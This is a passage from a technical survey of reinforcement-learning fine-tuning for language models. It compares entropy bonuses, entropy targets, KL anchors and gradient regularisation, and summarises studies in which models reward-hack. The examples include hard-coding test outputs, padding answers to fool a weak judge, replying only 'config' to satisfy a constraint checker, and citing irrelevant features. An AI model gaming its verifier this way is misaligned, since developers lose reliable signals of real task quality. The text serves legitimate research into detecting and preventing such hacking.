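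An audit can still miss rare hacks. If the policy always hacks on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others, an audit of 100 responses to randomly chosen prompts misses the hack 90% of the time. The reset then goes ahead, and the new reference hacks every time on those prompts. Sampling more heavily from prompts where the reward has risen suddenly, or where the policy has moved furthest from M0, would make the audit more likely to catch the hack. Measuring the distance from M0 requires the developer to keep a copy of it after it has stopped being the reference.

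## Entropy bonuses and entropy targets

A recipe with reference resets still compares the policy with an earlier model, but entropy control does not. The trainer monitors the current policy's entropy and acts when it falls too low, most simply by adding α times the entropy to the objective. This bonus pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution rather than toward the starting model, M0, even though M0 is fairly varied.

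### A KL penalty with uniform noise as its reference

Let u be the distribution that gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. The current policy's KL divergence from u is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{1/V} = \log V - H(\pi)$$

so the entropy H(π) equals log V minus that divergence. Because log V is constant, adding α times the entropy has the same effect on training as subtracting α times the KL from u. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty whose reference model picks every token at random. In the three-token example, log V is 1.10 nats, M0 is 0.07 nats from u and the current policy is 0.30 nats from it.

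Unlike ratio clipping, the entropy bonus keeps the same reference for the whole run and still pulls the model toward it when every response earns the same reward. But a model's distance from u is almost useless for judging its distance from M0. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average entropy of 0.37 nats for its model before training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a model is 11.1 nats per token from u, and it would be only 11.5 nats away if it became fully deterministic.

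Two policies can have equal entropy but share almost no likely tokens. For example, one policy might put most of its probability on tokens A, B and C, which begin honest solutions to a programming task, while the other distributes its probability the same way over D, E and F, which begin programs that hard-code the expected test outputs.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
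| First policy | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.198 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.09 |
| Second policy | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.198 | 1.09 |

The two distributions have the same entropy, but the total variation distance between them is 0.98 and the KL divergence is 4.5 nats.

### The optimum with both terms

A recipe can combine an entropy bonus with a KL penalty to M0. For one prompt, the objective is then the expected reward plus αH(π) minus β times the KL from ρ, M0's distribution. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

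$$\pi^*(y) \propto \exp\!\left( \frac{R(y) + \beta \log \rho(y)}{\alpha + \beta} \right) = \rho(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\, e^{R(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With α = 0, this is the optimum with the KL penalty alone. With β = 0, the optimum no longer depends on M0, so all responses with the same reward get the same probability, including those that M0 would almost never write. When both are positive, the bonus flattens M0's distribution, much as a higher sampling temperature would.

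On the earlier prompt, M0 answers correctly with probability 0.499 and hacks with probability 0.001. In the table, the correct answer and the hack are each a single response, and α + β stays at 0.1 so that the reward has the same weight in every row.

| Entropy coefficient α | KL coefficient β | Hacks as a share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.3% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 35% |
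| 0.1 | 0 | 50% |

The ratio of α to β determines this share, which would be 36% with NVIDIA's β of 0.0001 and an entropy coefficient α of 0.001. Adding an entropy bonus to a weak KL penalty can thus remove most of M0's remaining influence on the optimum, although a real run may stop long before reaching that optimum.

### Why entropy collapses

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the collapse to a covariance. A language model gives each token a score, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If one update changes the score of token a by Δz(a), then for a small step

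$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big( \log \pi(a),\ \Delta z(a) \big)$$

In the natural policy gradient, Δz(a) is proportional to the token's advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the likely tokens have high advantages, and rises when a rare token has a high advantage. In the three-token example, where the current policy has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a step size of 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.03 nats if only A earns a reward and raises it by about 0.015 nats if only C does.

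Pretrained models tend to be right when they are confident, so the covariance starts high. Cui and colleagues found that it declined during training but stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. Some of this drop in entropy is just the model becoming more confident in answers that were already good.

They trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, with no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Validation score R and entropy H fitted a simple curve:

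$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. As entropy approaches zero, the score approaches a ceiling of b − a. If a were 0.1 and b were 0.6, for example, entropies of 1, 0.5 and 0 nats would give scores of 0.33, 0.44 and 0.50.

The curve describes runs without entropy control, and it doesn't establish that low entropy causes the plateau. The relation between entropy and performance is much weaker across different training methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 77.2% for the best method in the comparison.

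In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) argue that entropy over the whole run matters more than its final value. In their experiments, checkpoints from runs with more cumulative entropy tended to have higher test accuracy. They also found that rounding error causes some of the entropy collapse. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which biases the computed ratios upwards. Tokens therefore reach the upper clip bound too early and the lower one too late. Rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but after the team removed it and switched to a more precise number format, entropy in a DAPO run rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

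### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues propose two remedies that act on very few tokens. For each sampled token, the trainer subtracts the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplies the two differences. Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those with a large positive product and discards their gradients. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the original settings as a product between 1 and 5, with 0.02% of all tokens selected. KL-Cov instead adds a KL penalty for the tokens with the largest products.

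*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives the KL-Cov penalty as the KL from the old policy to the current one, with a coefficient of 1, on the top 0.02% of tokens. The old policy is the behaviour policy, so KL-Cov is a trust region on those tokens and, despite its name, does not penalise distance from M0.

According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, the approach beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's reported gain on AIME 2024 and 2025 was about 15 points.

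The settings imply that Clip-Cov mostly stops training from suppressing rare tokens in failed attempts, and rarely affects high-probability tokens in correct responses. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3, and take the advantages from the earlier group of one correct and three wrong responses. A token with probability 0.99 in the correct response has a product of 0.5, which is below the threshold, while a token with probability 0.01 in a wrong response has a product of 2.5. A rare token that begins a successful hack has a large negative product, so neither method restrains it.

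Clip-Cov has had mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, reports that it kept entropy in a slowly falling band, from about 0.73 to 0.64, in an agent run where earlier attempts at control had failed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the MATH500 accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the failure, nearly all responses were wrong, so in most updates the rewards did not differ and the Clip-Cov mask was inactive. A KL penalty to M0 would still have had a gradient.

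### The fixed bonus and large vocabularies

Entropy bonuses have long been standard in reinforcement learning for games and robots, where an agent chooses among a small number of actions. A language model chooses among far more tokens, almost all of which make no sense in a given context. If one token has nearly all the probability, moving 1% of it to a single sensible alternative adds 0.056 nats of entropy. Spreading the same 1% evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 adds 0.17 nats, three times as much. If 1% were spread this way at every position, a response of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten random tokens, and only about one response in 23,000 would contain none.

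*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports this outcome in a training run. Before training, sensible tokens had nearly all the probability at the first position of a response. After training with an ordinary entropy bonus, the distribution at that position was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a bound on how far such a policy can fall short of the best reward. One term in the bound is a bias that remains even after training has converged:

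$$\alpha \left( T \log V - \log N \right)$$

Here T is the response length and N is the number of optimal responses. The bias is α times the expression in brackets, which is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution over optimal responses and the uniform distribution over all possible strings. With T = 1,000, V = 100,000 and two acceptable tokens at every position, the bracket is about 10,800. At α = 0.002, one of Shen's settings, the bias term is about 22, while a verifier's reward can't exceed 1, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Since training usually ends far from the optimum, a fixed bonus can still be harmless or even useful.

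Entropy bonuses have had mixed results. *TRE* (2026) found that a mild bonus helped when the maximum response was short and hurt when it was long, which is consistent with the junk-token arithmetic. Cui and colleagues found simple entropy regularisation ineffective, but the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* reports that in early runs, a coefficient of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have had strong results both with and without explicit bonuses, and concludes that the importance of these bonuses depends heavily on context.

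Shen's remedy, AEnt, computes the entropy bonus over only the policy's more probable tokens in each context, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. It also raises the bonus coefficient when this clamped entropy falls below a set range and lowers it when the entropy rises above that range. The table shows Shen's results averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
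|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with a fixed entropy bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

AEnt gained about two to three points over GRPO. It is unclear why the clamp helps. Taken literally, the setting for the first model discards only the least likely third of the vocabulary, which lowers the maximum entropy by just 0.4 nats out of more than 11. In an ablation, a constant coefficient scored about as well as the adaptive one, but entropy and response length grew out of control. By the same identity as before, the clamped bonus is a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution over the retained tokens. The current policy determines which tokens are retained, so if training makes a hack's tokens likely and an honest solution's tokens very unlikely, the clamp may discard the honest solution's tokens while keeping the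 hack's.

### Entropy targets

Skywork's team found that the right coefficient for the entropy bonus depended strongly on the data, so it chose a target entropy and let the trainer set the coefficient. The coefficient starts at zero, rises by 0.005 per step when measured entropy is below the target of 0.2 nats, and falls by the same amount when entropy is above it, presumably stopping at zero. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target, so the target acts as a floor. In the run for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, entropy generally stayed above this floor and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily.

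The target can also come from M0. One baseline in *Revisiting Entropy* uses the 0.37 nats measured before training, and Petrenko and colleagues use the entropy of the first batch. M0 then influences the run only through a single number, and the two policies in the six-token table would meet the same target equally well.

Petrenko and colleagues present two controllers. One of them, REPO, subtracts a multiple of each token's log-probability from its advantage. They prove that one version, REPO-D, is exactly equivalent to an entropy bonus but uses less memory, because it needs only the sampled token's probability. The version they tested, REPO-R, multiplies positive advantages by 1 − ζ log π and negative ones by 1 + ζ log π. The controller doubles ζ when entropy is below the target and halves it when entropy is above, and it can make ζ negative to reduce entropy.

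REPO-R favors rare tokens, whereas a KL penalty discourages them. At ζ = 0.05, the largest value allowed, a successful token with probability 0.001 has its advantage multiplied by 1.35, while one with probability 0.9 gains only 0.5%. An unsuccessful token with probability 0.001 gets about two-thirds of its usual penalty. A rare hack therefore gains probability faster when it passes and loses it more slowly when it fails. The boost fades as the hack becomes common, but no penalty replaces it.

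ADAPO, the second controller, adjusts DAPO's upper clip bound between 1.2 and 1.32. It raises the bound when entropy is too low. This works because, as Park and colleagues showed, clipping at the upper bound reduces entropy. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated apps by writing code, and on AIME 2024 with responses limited to 4,096 tokens. RLOO makes a single update per batch, so it doesn't need clipping.

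| Method | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | Entropy change | AIME 2024 | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77% | 61% | −36% | 53% | +28% |
| GRPO | 67% | 46% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| GRPO with adaptive entropy bonus | 71% | 49% | +27% | not given | not given |
| REPO-R on GRPO | 73% | 54% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| DAPO | 73% | 52% | +298% | 43% | +519% |
| ADAPO | 78% | 58% | +102% | 46% | +198% |

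On AppWorld, both controllers improved on the methods they modify. On AIME, GRPO's entropy didn't collapse, and REPO-R scored slightly lower than GRPO. RLOO did best or nearly best throughout, even though it lost a third of its entropy on AppWorld. Avoiding repeated updates on old samples may therefore matter as much as controlling entropy directly.

Preserving entropy helped more clearly when the team trained a model on one task and then on the other. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage, while those first trained with DAPO or REPO-R could still explore. Developers who expect to correct a model's behaviour with further training therefore have a reason to preserve entropy.

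### Entropy ratio clipping

*Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares the current policy's entropy with the old policy's instead of setting a target. At each position, the trainer divides the current entropy by the old one and discards the token's gradient if the result is outside 0.95 to 1.05. The ordinary clip on the probability ratio still applies.

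Su and colleagues call this a global constraint because entropy depends on the whole vocabulary, whereas the ordinary clip checks only the sampled token. In their example, the old policy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0, and the new policy gives them 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. If the first token is sampled, its ratio is 0.96, so the clip has no effect. But entropy has risen from 0.42 to 0.67 nats, which the entropy constraint would detect. If all of the 0.15 had instead moved from the third token to the second, the entropy ratio would be exactly 1 and neither rule would detect the change.

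The constraint is global across tokens, but it does not limit the total change in entropy over a run. Because the old policy changes with every batch, entropy could halve in 14 batches or double in 15 even if every position stayed within the limit. Once the ratio is outside the interval, the trainer discards updates that would bring it back as well as those that would push it further out.

The rule raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% with DAPO to 55.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 65.3% to 66.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The published version (2026) reports that the rule discarded about 20% of tokens, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary clip. The rule also outperformed a KL penalty with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.5, but that penalty measured distance from the old policy, so the comparison doesn't show how the rule compares with a penalty on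 distance from M0.

The same version includes a small test of side effects. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics lowered its score on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, from 16.8% to 15.0% with GRPO and 15.6% with DAPO. With entropy ratio clipping, the score rose to 17.7%. The differences are small, but they suggest that steadier updates can reduce unintended changes even without a reference to M0.

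| Control | What the trainer compares the policy with | What it retains of M0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed entropy bonus | uniform choice over the vocabulary | nothing |
| AEnt | uniform choice over the current policy's likelier tokens | nothing |
| Skywork's target | 0.2 nats | nothing |
| REPO-R and ADAPO | entropy of the first batch | one number |
| KL-Cov | behaviour policy, at 0.02% of tokens | nothing |
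| Entropy ratio clipping | behaviour policy's entropy at each position | nothing |

### Why NVIDIA kept a KL term

*Scaling Up RL* reports that clip-higher, a KL penalty and an adaptive entropy bonus modelled on Skywork's each slowed entropy collapse compared with GRPO without a penalty. NVIDIA judged the adaptive bonus the most flexible but disliked having to calibrate its target, which added another sensitive setting. It instead combined clip-higher with a KL penalty of β = 0.0001, because it considered those two methods more robust. Raising the sampling temperature had only delayed the collapse.

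A KL penalty preserves entropy differently from an entropy bonus. The gradient of GRPO's usual penalty pulls each token's score in proportion to ρ − π, the gap between its probability under M0 and its current probability. Suppose two tokens both have a current probability of 0.003, but M0 gave one 0.3 and the other almost zero. The KL penalty raises the first token's score strongly and lowers the second's slightly, while an entropy bonus raises both equally.

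NVIDIA's team expects the penalty to reduce overfitting to spurious rewards, in addition to preventing runaway divergence. But its comparison of the four versions tracked training dynamics and did not test for reward hacking.

### Entropy and reward hacking

An entropy floor can make a hack easier to reverse. Suppose a policy hacks 99% of the time and answers correctly the other 1%. A group of 16 responses then has a 15% chance of including a correct one, so there will soon be correct answers to reinforce once the developer repairs the verifier. If the policy answers correctly only 0.01% of the time, that chance falls to 0.16%.

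A floor on average entropy doesn't guarantee that the policy will still produce honest solutions. At an average of 0.2 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has 200 nats of entropy in total. If the choice between an honest solution and a hack comes down to two possible tokens at one position, that choice contributes at most 0.69 nats. The policy can therefore produce the hack every time and still meet the target by varying variable names, comments and phrasing.

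Hacks can also have more entropy than honest answers. Suppose a task has two acceptable honest programs and 1,000 different programs that hard-code the expected outputs, and the verifier accepts all of them. With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, all 1,002 programs are equally likely at the optimum, so 99.8% of accepted responses are hacks. The bonus favours whichever kind of answer can be written in more ways, and a developer has no reason to expect that to be the honest kind.

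Entropy can rise while a hack spreads. If the hack's probability grows from 0.001 to 0.5, the entropy of the choice between hacking and answering honestly rises from 0.008 to 0.69 nats. It falls only once the hack's probability exceeds 0.5. Until then, the rise looks like healthy exploration on an entropy plot, and a controller with an entropy floor would not respond.

Few experiments measure entropy and reward hacking together. Cui and colleagues chose tasks with verifiable answers partly to avoid hacking, and the tests of AEnt, REPO, ADAPO and entropy ratio clipping report accuracy but no hack rates. The closest is an experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the entropy target of 0.2, no KL penalty and a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. In one version, the trainer gave responses that ran past the limit an advantage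 of zero and left them out of the group average.

A wrong answer then carried a penalty but an unfinished one did not. The share of unfinished responses climbed steadily. Accuracy among finished responses rose while overall accuracy fell, and the team called this a form of reward hacking. Two other versions used the same entropy target but kept unfinished responses in the group average, and their overall accuracy kept rising. This change to the advantage calculation prevented the hack, which entropy control alone had not done. Since no version had a KL penalty, we can't tell from this experiment whether a penalty for diverging from M0 would also have prevented it.

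## Reward hacking in runs with and without an anchor

To test whether an anchor prevents reward hacking, an experiment needs a flawed reward, a separate measure of the true reward, and a matching run without the anchor. Skywork's experiment with unfinished responses had no matching run. Three studies from 2026 compare different strengths of KL penalty, and a fourth measures the true reward exactly but never uses a penalty.

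### A weak judge and an exact check on the same problems

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, under two kinds of reward. For the first, a program compared the final answer with the known answer. For the second, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rated the response's correctness from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer. Both rewards added points for following a set format. The KL penalty's coefficient was β = 0.05. The table gives accuracy on test problems. Gradient regularisation, in the last row, is the paper's replacement for the penalty.

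| Training | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When trained with the judge and no KL penalty, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. In the smaller model's run, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early, and the model filled its responses with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge gave these responses high scores even though its prompt included the correct answer.

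With the judge, the KL penalty prevented the larger model's collapse, but accuracy still ended 17 points lower than with the same penalty and the exact check. For the smaller model, the penalty raised accuracy with the judge by only 3.5 points, about the same as the spread between the three unpenalised runs. The 1.5B results come from single runs, so the size of the penalty's effect there is uncertain, though a gap of 54 points is unlikely to be chance.

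With the exact check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 7.9 points and the larger one's by 0.5. One likely reason is that the smaller model started at 3%, so the penalty pulled it towards a policy that almost never earned the reward for a correct answer. The team also took β from its earlier experiments without tuning it for mathematics, and a smaller value might have lowered the scores less.

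The reward with the exact check was also imperfect, because it gave up to 3 points for format and only 2 for a correct answer. Without regularisation, the 0.5B model concentrated on the format points, and its accuracy suffered. The KL penalty didn't correct this imbalance.

### How gradient regularisation works

Gradient regularisation penalises the squared length of the reward gradient, so that training favours the flatter optima that the team also credits for the success of reference resets. Computing the gradient of that penalty exactly would be expensive. The trainer approximates it in four steps:

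1. It computes the gradient of the loss, g₁, on a batch of responses. The loss is roughly the negative of the reward.
2. It moves the parameters a small distance, ε times g₁, in the direction that makes the loss worse.
3. It computes the gradient again at that point, g₂, using the same responses.
4. It returns to the original parameters and updates them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the regularisation.

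In the GSM8K runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so they cancel and the update is g₂, apart from limits on the gradient's size. Where the reward curve is getting steeper, the slope just behind the current point is gentler than the slope at that point, so g₂ is smaller than g₁ and the model moves into the steep region more slowly. Near the top of a peak, the slope behind is steeper, so the update pushes harder towards the top, where the gradient is zero.

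The method adds little time to training. In the team's runs on MATH, a harder set of problems, it lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

In the unregularised run with the judge, the gradient grew as true accuracy collapsed, which supports the idea that the hack lay in a steep region. On the TL;DR summarisation task, strong gradient regularisation made the reward model more accurate on the policy's summaries than it had been at the start. The team didn't see this improvement with a KL penalty or reference resets.

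The MATH runs used an exact answer check and lasted 1,000 steps. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without regularisation and to 57.6% with it. On the hardest fifth of problems, accuracy without regularisation rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3%. With regularisation it reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues interpret the decline as a form of reward hacking in which the model concentrates on easy questions. But accuracy also fell after step 250 on the second-easiest group. The reward also included a bonus for numbered lists and words such as "First" and "Next", worth up to half as much as a correct answer, and pursuing it might explain some of the decline. The team did not test a KL penalty on MATH.

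Gradient regularisation doesn't use M0, so it doesn't move a policy that always passes a faulty test suite, where the reward gradient is already zero. The method did better than a KL penalty in all four GSM8K comparisons, but those involved a judge with erratic scores and a reward that overvalued format, so they don't show how it would handle a hack that always works.

### An accurate check that leaves out the answer

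A verifier can check a response accurately and still be easy to exploit. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that combine a request with a constraint on the output. A program checks only the constraint, not whether the response answers the request. One prompt asked what a piece of code does and required that no word appear more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave a short explanation that met the constraint. After training, its whole response was the word "config", which also passed.

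The team trained five configurations of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with a KL coefficient of β = 0.001 on 95,373 prompts, mostly for four epochs. On IFBench, a benchmark with this kind of constraint, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored quality, so those scores are less certain than an exact check, but the drop is large and examples like "config" leave little doubt about its cause.

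Quality also fell, by 1.3 points, on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training. A worse answer could not increase the reward on these prompts, so the behaviour had spread beyond the prompts where it did. The largest losses came on constraints about individual words, which the models had rarely satisfied before training. This fits the earlier argument that hacking raises reward most where M0 seldom succeeds without it.

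For Qwen3-1.7B, the team repeated the training with KL coefficients from 0 to 0.05:

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Verifier reward, β = 0.001 | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Verifier reward, β = 0.05 | 23.0% | 3.98 |
| CALIF, β = 0.001 | 28.8% | 4.01 |

Reward hacking remained severe with a KL coefficient of 0.001, which is typical of reasoning recipes that keep the penalty. Raising the coefficient to 0.05 preserved quality completely, but the model learned almost nothing.

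The formula for the optimal policy predicts a much better outcome. At β = 0.05, it multiplies the odds of a passing response by e²⁰, or about 500 million. A model that passes 22% of the time on a prompt could therefore pass almost always while keeping M0's mix of good and poor answers among the responses that pass. The actual run stayed close to M0, probably in part because a network cannot make passing responses more likely without also changing many other tokens, and the penalty applies to those changes too. IFBench's constraints also differ from those used in training, so some improvement on the training constraints may not have carried over.

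CALIF, the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, instead uses M0 to set a likelihood range for each request. Before training, M0 generates one answer with the constraint and one without it. The trainer then removes the constraint from the prompt and computes each answer's average log-probability per token under M0. These two values are the ends of the range. During training, a response that satisfies at least part of the constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if its own value lies within the range. A response above the range earns no reward, and one below it keeps the ordinary verifier reward.

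The upper limit is necessary because likelihood under M0 is a proxy that training can exploit. When the team rewarded likelihood without a limit, average response length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of the text was repetition, and quality fell to 1.91. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so M0 gives them high probability. A KL penalty contains a similar likelihood term but also an entropy term, which discourages the policy from settling on a few predictable strings.

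CALIF still improved constraint satisfaction and largely preserved quality when the team set β to zero. This result is consistent with Moya and colleagues' Proposition 4.3, which shows that the verifier's labels alone can't guarantee selective control. CALIF also relies on the assumption that replies M0 would plausibly write to the bare request tend to answer it, and this assumption held well enough for these prompts.

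The same pattern appears in released models. The Allen Institute removed the KL loss when training Olmo 3 and reported no over-optimisation. However, Yoon and colleagues compared three Olmo 3 models with their checkpoints from just before reinforcement learning and found that constraint satisfaction had risen and answer quality had fallen in all three. The comparison shows that over-optimisation can go undetected on a developer's usual benchmarks. It doesn't show that removing the penalty caused the over-optimisation, since hacking also occurred at β = 0.001.

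### Whether a penalty improves the trade-off

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large reward model in place of human preferences and trained policies against smaller reward models that imitated it. As a policy moved away from M0, the proxy reward from the smaller model kept rising, while the true reward from the large model rose and then fell. A KL penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given distance from M0 but didn't measurably improve the true reward at that distance. In their setting, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early. They cautioned that this finding might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

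According to that account, a developer who can measure the true reward gains little from the penalty, because choosing the best checkpoint achieves the same thing. Later evidence is mixed. In AlpacaFarm experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stopped runs early according to the win rate during training, and runs with the KL penalty still did better than runs without it at all three model sizes. If the penalty only had the same effect as early stopping, the gap should have been small. However, they also chose the best of several values of β, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well.

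Yoon and colleagues' results look more like the older finding. Raising β took the answers from poor to good but lowered constraint satisfaction from high to low. CALIF reached a combination of the two that no β in the sweep matched, because it changed what the reward measured. Reference resets also beat every constant β on TL;DR, so changing the training dynamics can sometimes improve the trade-off too.

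### When an anchor preserves the starting model's errors

A penalty that keeps the policy near M0 also preserves M0's mistakes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters learned to multiply two digits between 2 and 9. There are 64 such problems and 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate constant.

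M0 gave the correct answer with probability 0.44, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. After 400 steps without a KL penalty, the outcome depended on how widely the accepted error was shared:

| Accepted wrong answer | Wrong share of accepted answers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different for every problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| Same for all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Training nearly eliminated the hacks in the first case because all the problems shared one set of parameters. If "37" counts as correct for only one problem, training on the other 63 makes the model less likely to write "37" on any of them, including that one. If it counts as correct for every problem, training on each one makes "37" more likely on all the others. The effect of sharing disappeared when the team gave each problem its own copy of the network.

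In the runs averaged in the second row, the final share of wrong answers ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds. At a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points.

Adding a KL penalty made the first case worse. At β = 0.3, the wrong share of accepted answers stayed at its starting value, and accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty. Most of this loss occurs because the optimum described in the earlier chapter on KL guarantees keeps accepted answers in the same proportions as M0. Even if every answer passed the verifier, a wrong share of 13% would limit accuracy to about 87%. The remaining loss comes from rejected answers, because β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by only 28.

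The same mathematics favours the penalty when an error is accepted on every problem. At the penalised optimum, the share of wrong answers would stay near 13%, whereas training without a penalty at the higher learning rate raised it above 70%. But Li and colleagues varied β only at the lower learning rate, where the average rise without a penalty was within the margin of error, so their results don't cover the case where the penalty should help most.

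The model is tiny, and the researchers planted the errors in its training data. Real language models can also share a type of error without producing identical text. Still, the experiment shows that staying near M0 is not always the cautious choice. It is cautious only if training would otherwise produce a worse mix of accepted answers than M0 does.

### Which verifier flaws a policy exploits

A verifier's error rate poorly predicts whether a model will learn to exploit the verifier. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to explain decisions made by access-control rules, such as whether an AI agent may send an email. Each decision depends on ten features, including the user's role and how they logged in. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features settle a decision. The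 true reward is high when an explanation cites a complete set of deciding features and few irrelevant ones.

The team trained the model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against several flawed versions of it. The listed training settings include no KL penalty, ratio clip or entropy term. The true reward started at 0.731. Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two seeds.

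| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Overlooks irrelevant features if the cited ones settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Counts deciding features but ignores irrelevant ones | 0.19 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.45 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.19 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated rule list | 0.07 | 0.875, 0.840 |
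| Language-model judge | 0.09 | 0.865 |

The second and third verifiers led to reward hacking. Because neither penalized padding, the model learned to cite nearly every feature, for example eight when three settled the decision. With the second verifier, the proxy reward reached 0.940 on held-out cases while the true reward fell to 0.667.

Random misreading did similar damage, but a developer would have noticed it because the noisy verifier's own scores were low too. When the verifier checked only the decision, almost every response stated the decision correctly, so all responses in a group usually earned the same reward. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps produced no update, and the model had little opportunity to hack or to improve.

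The language-model judge caused no measurable harm, even without a KL penalty. It extracted the cited features from each explanation, a narrower task than rating mathematical reasoning, and seldom ranked a worse explanation above a better one. The judge in the GSM8K runs, by contrast, rewarded stray brackets even though it had access to the correct answer. Knowing that a language model supplies the reward is therefore of little use to a developer, who learns more by testing whether the model ranks known good and bad responses correctly.

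The size of the drop in true reward in this study is uncertain. When the team repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, the second verifier lowered the true reward in all ten runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. The team tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

### Clip bounds and entropy terms remain untested

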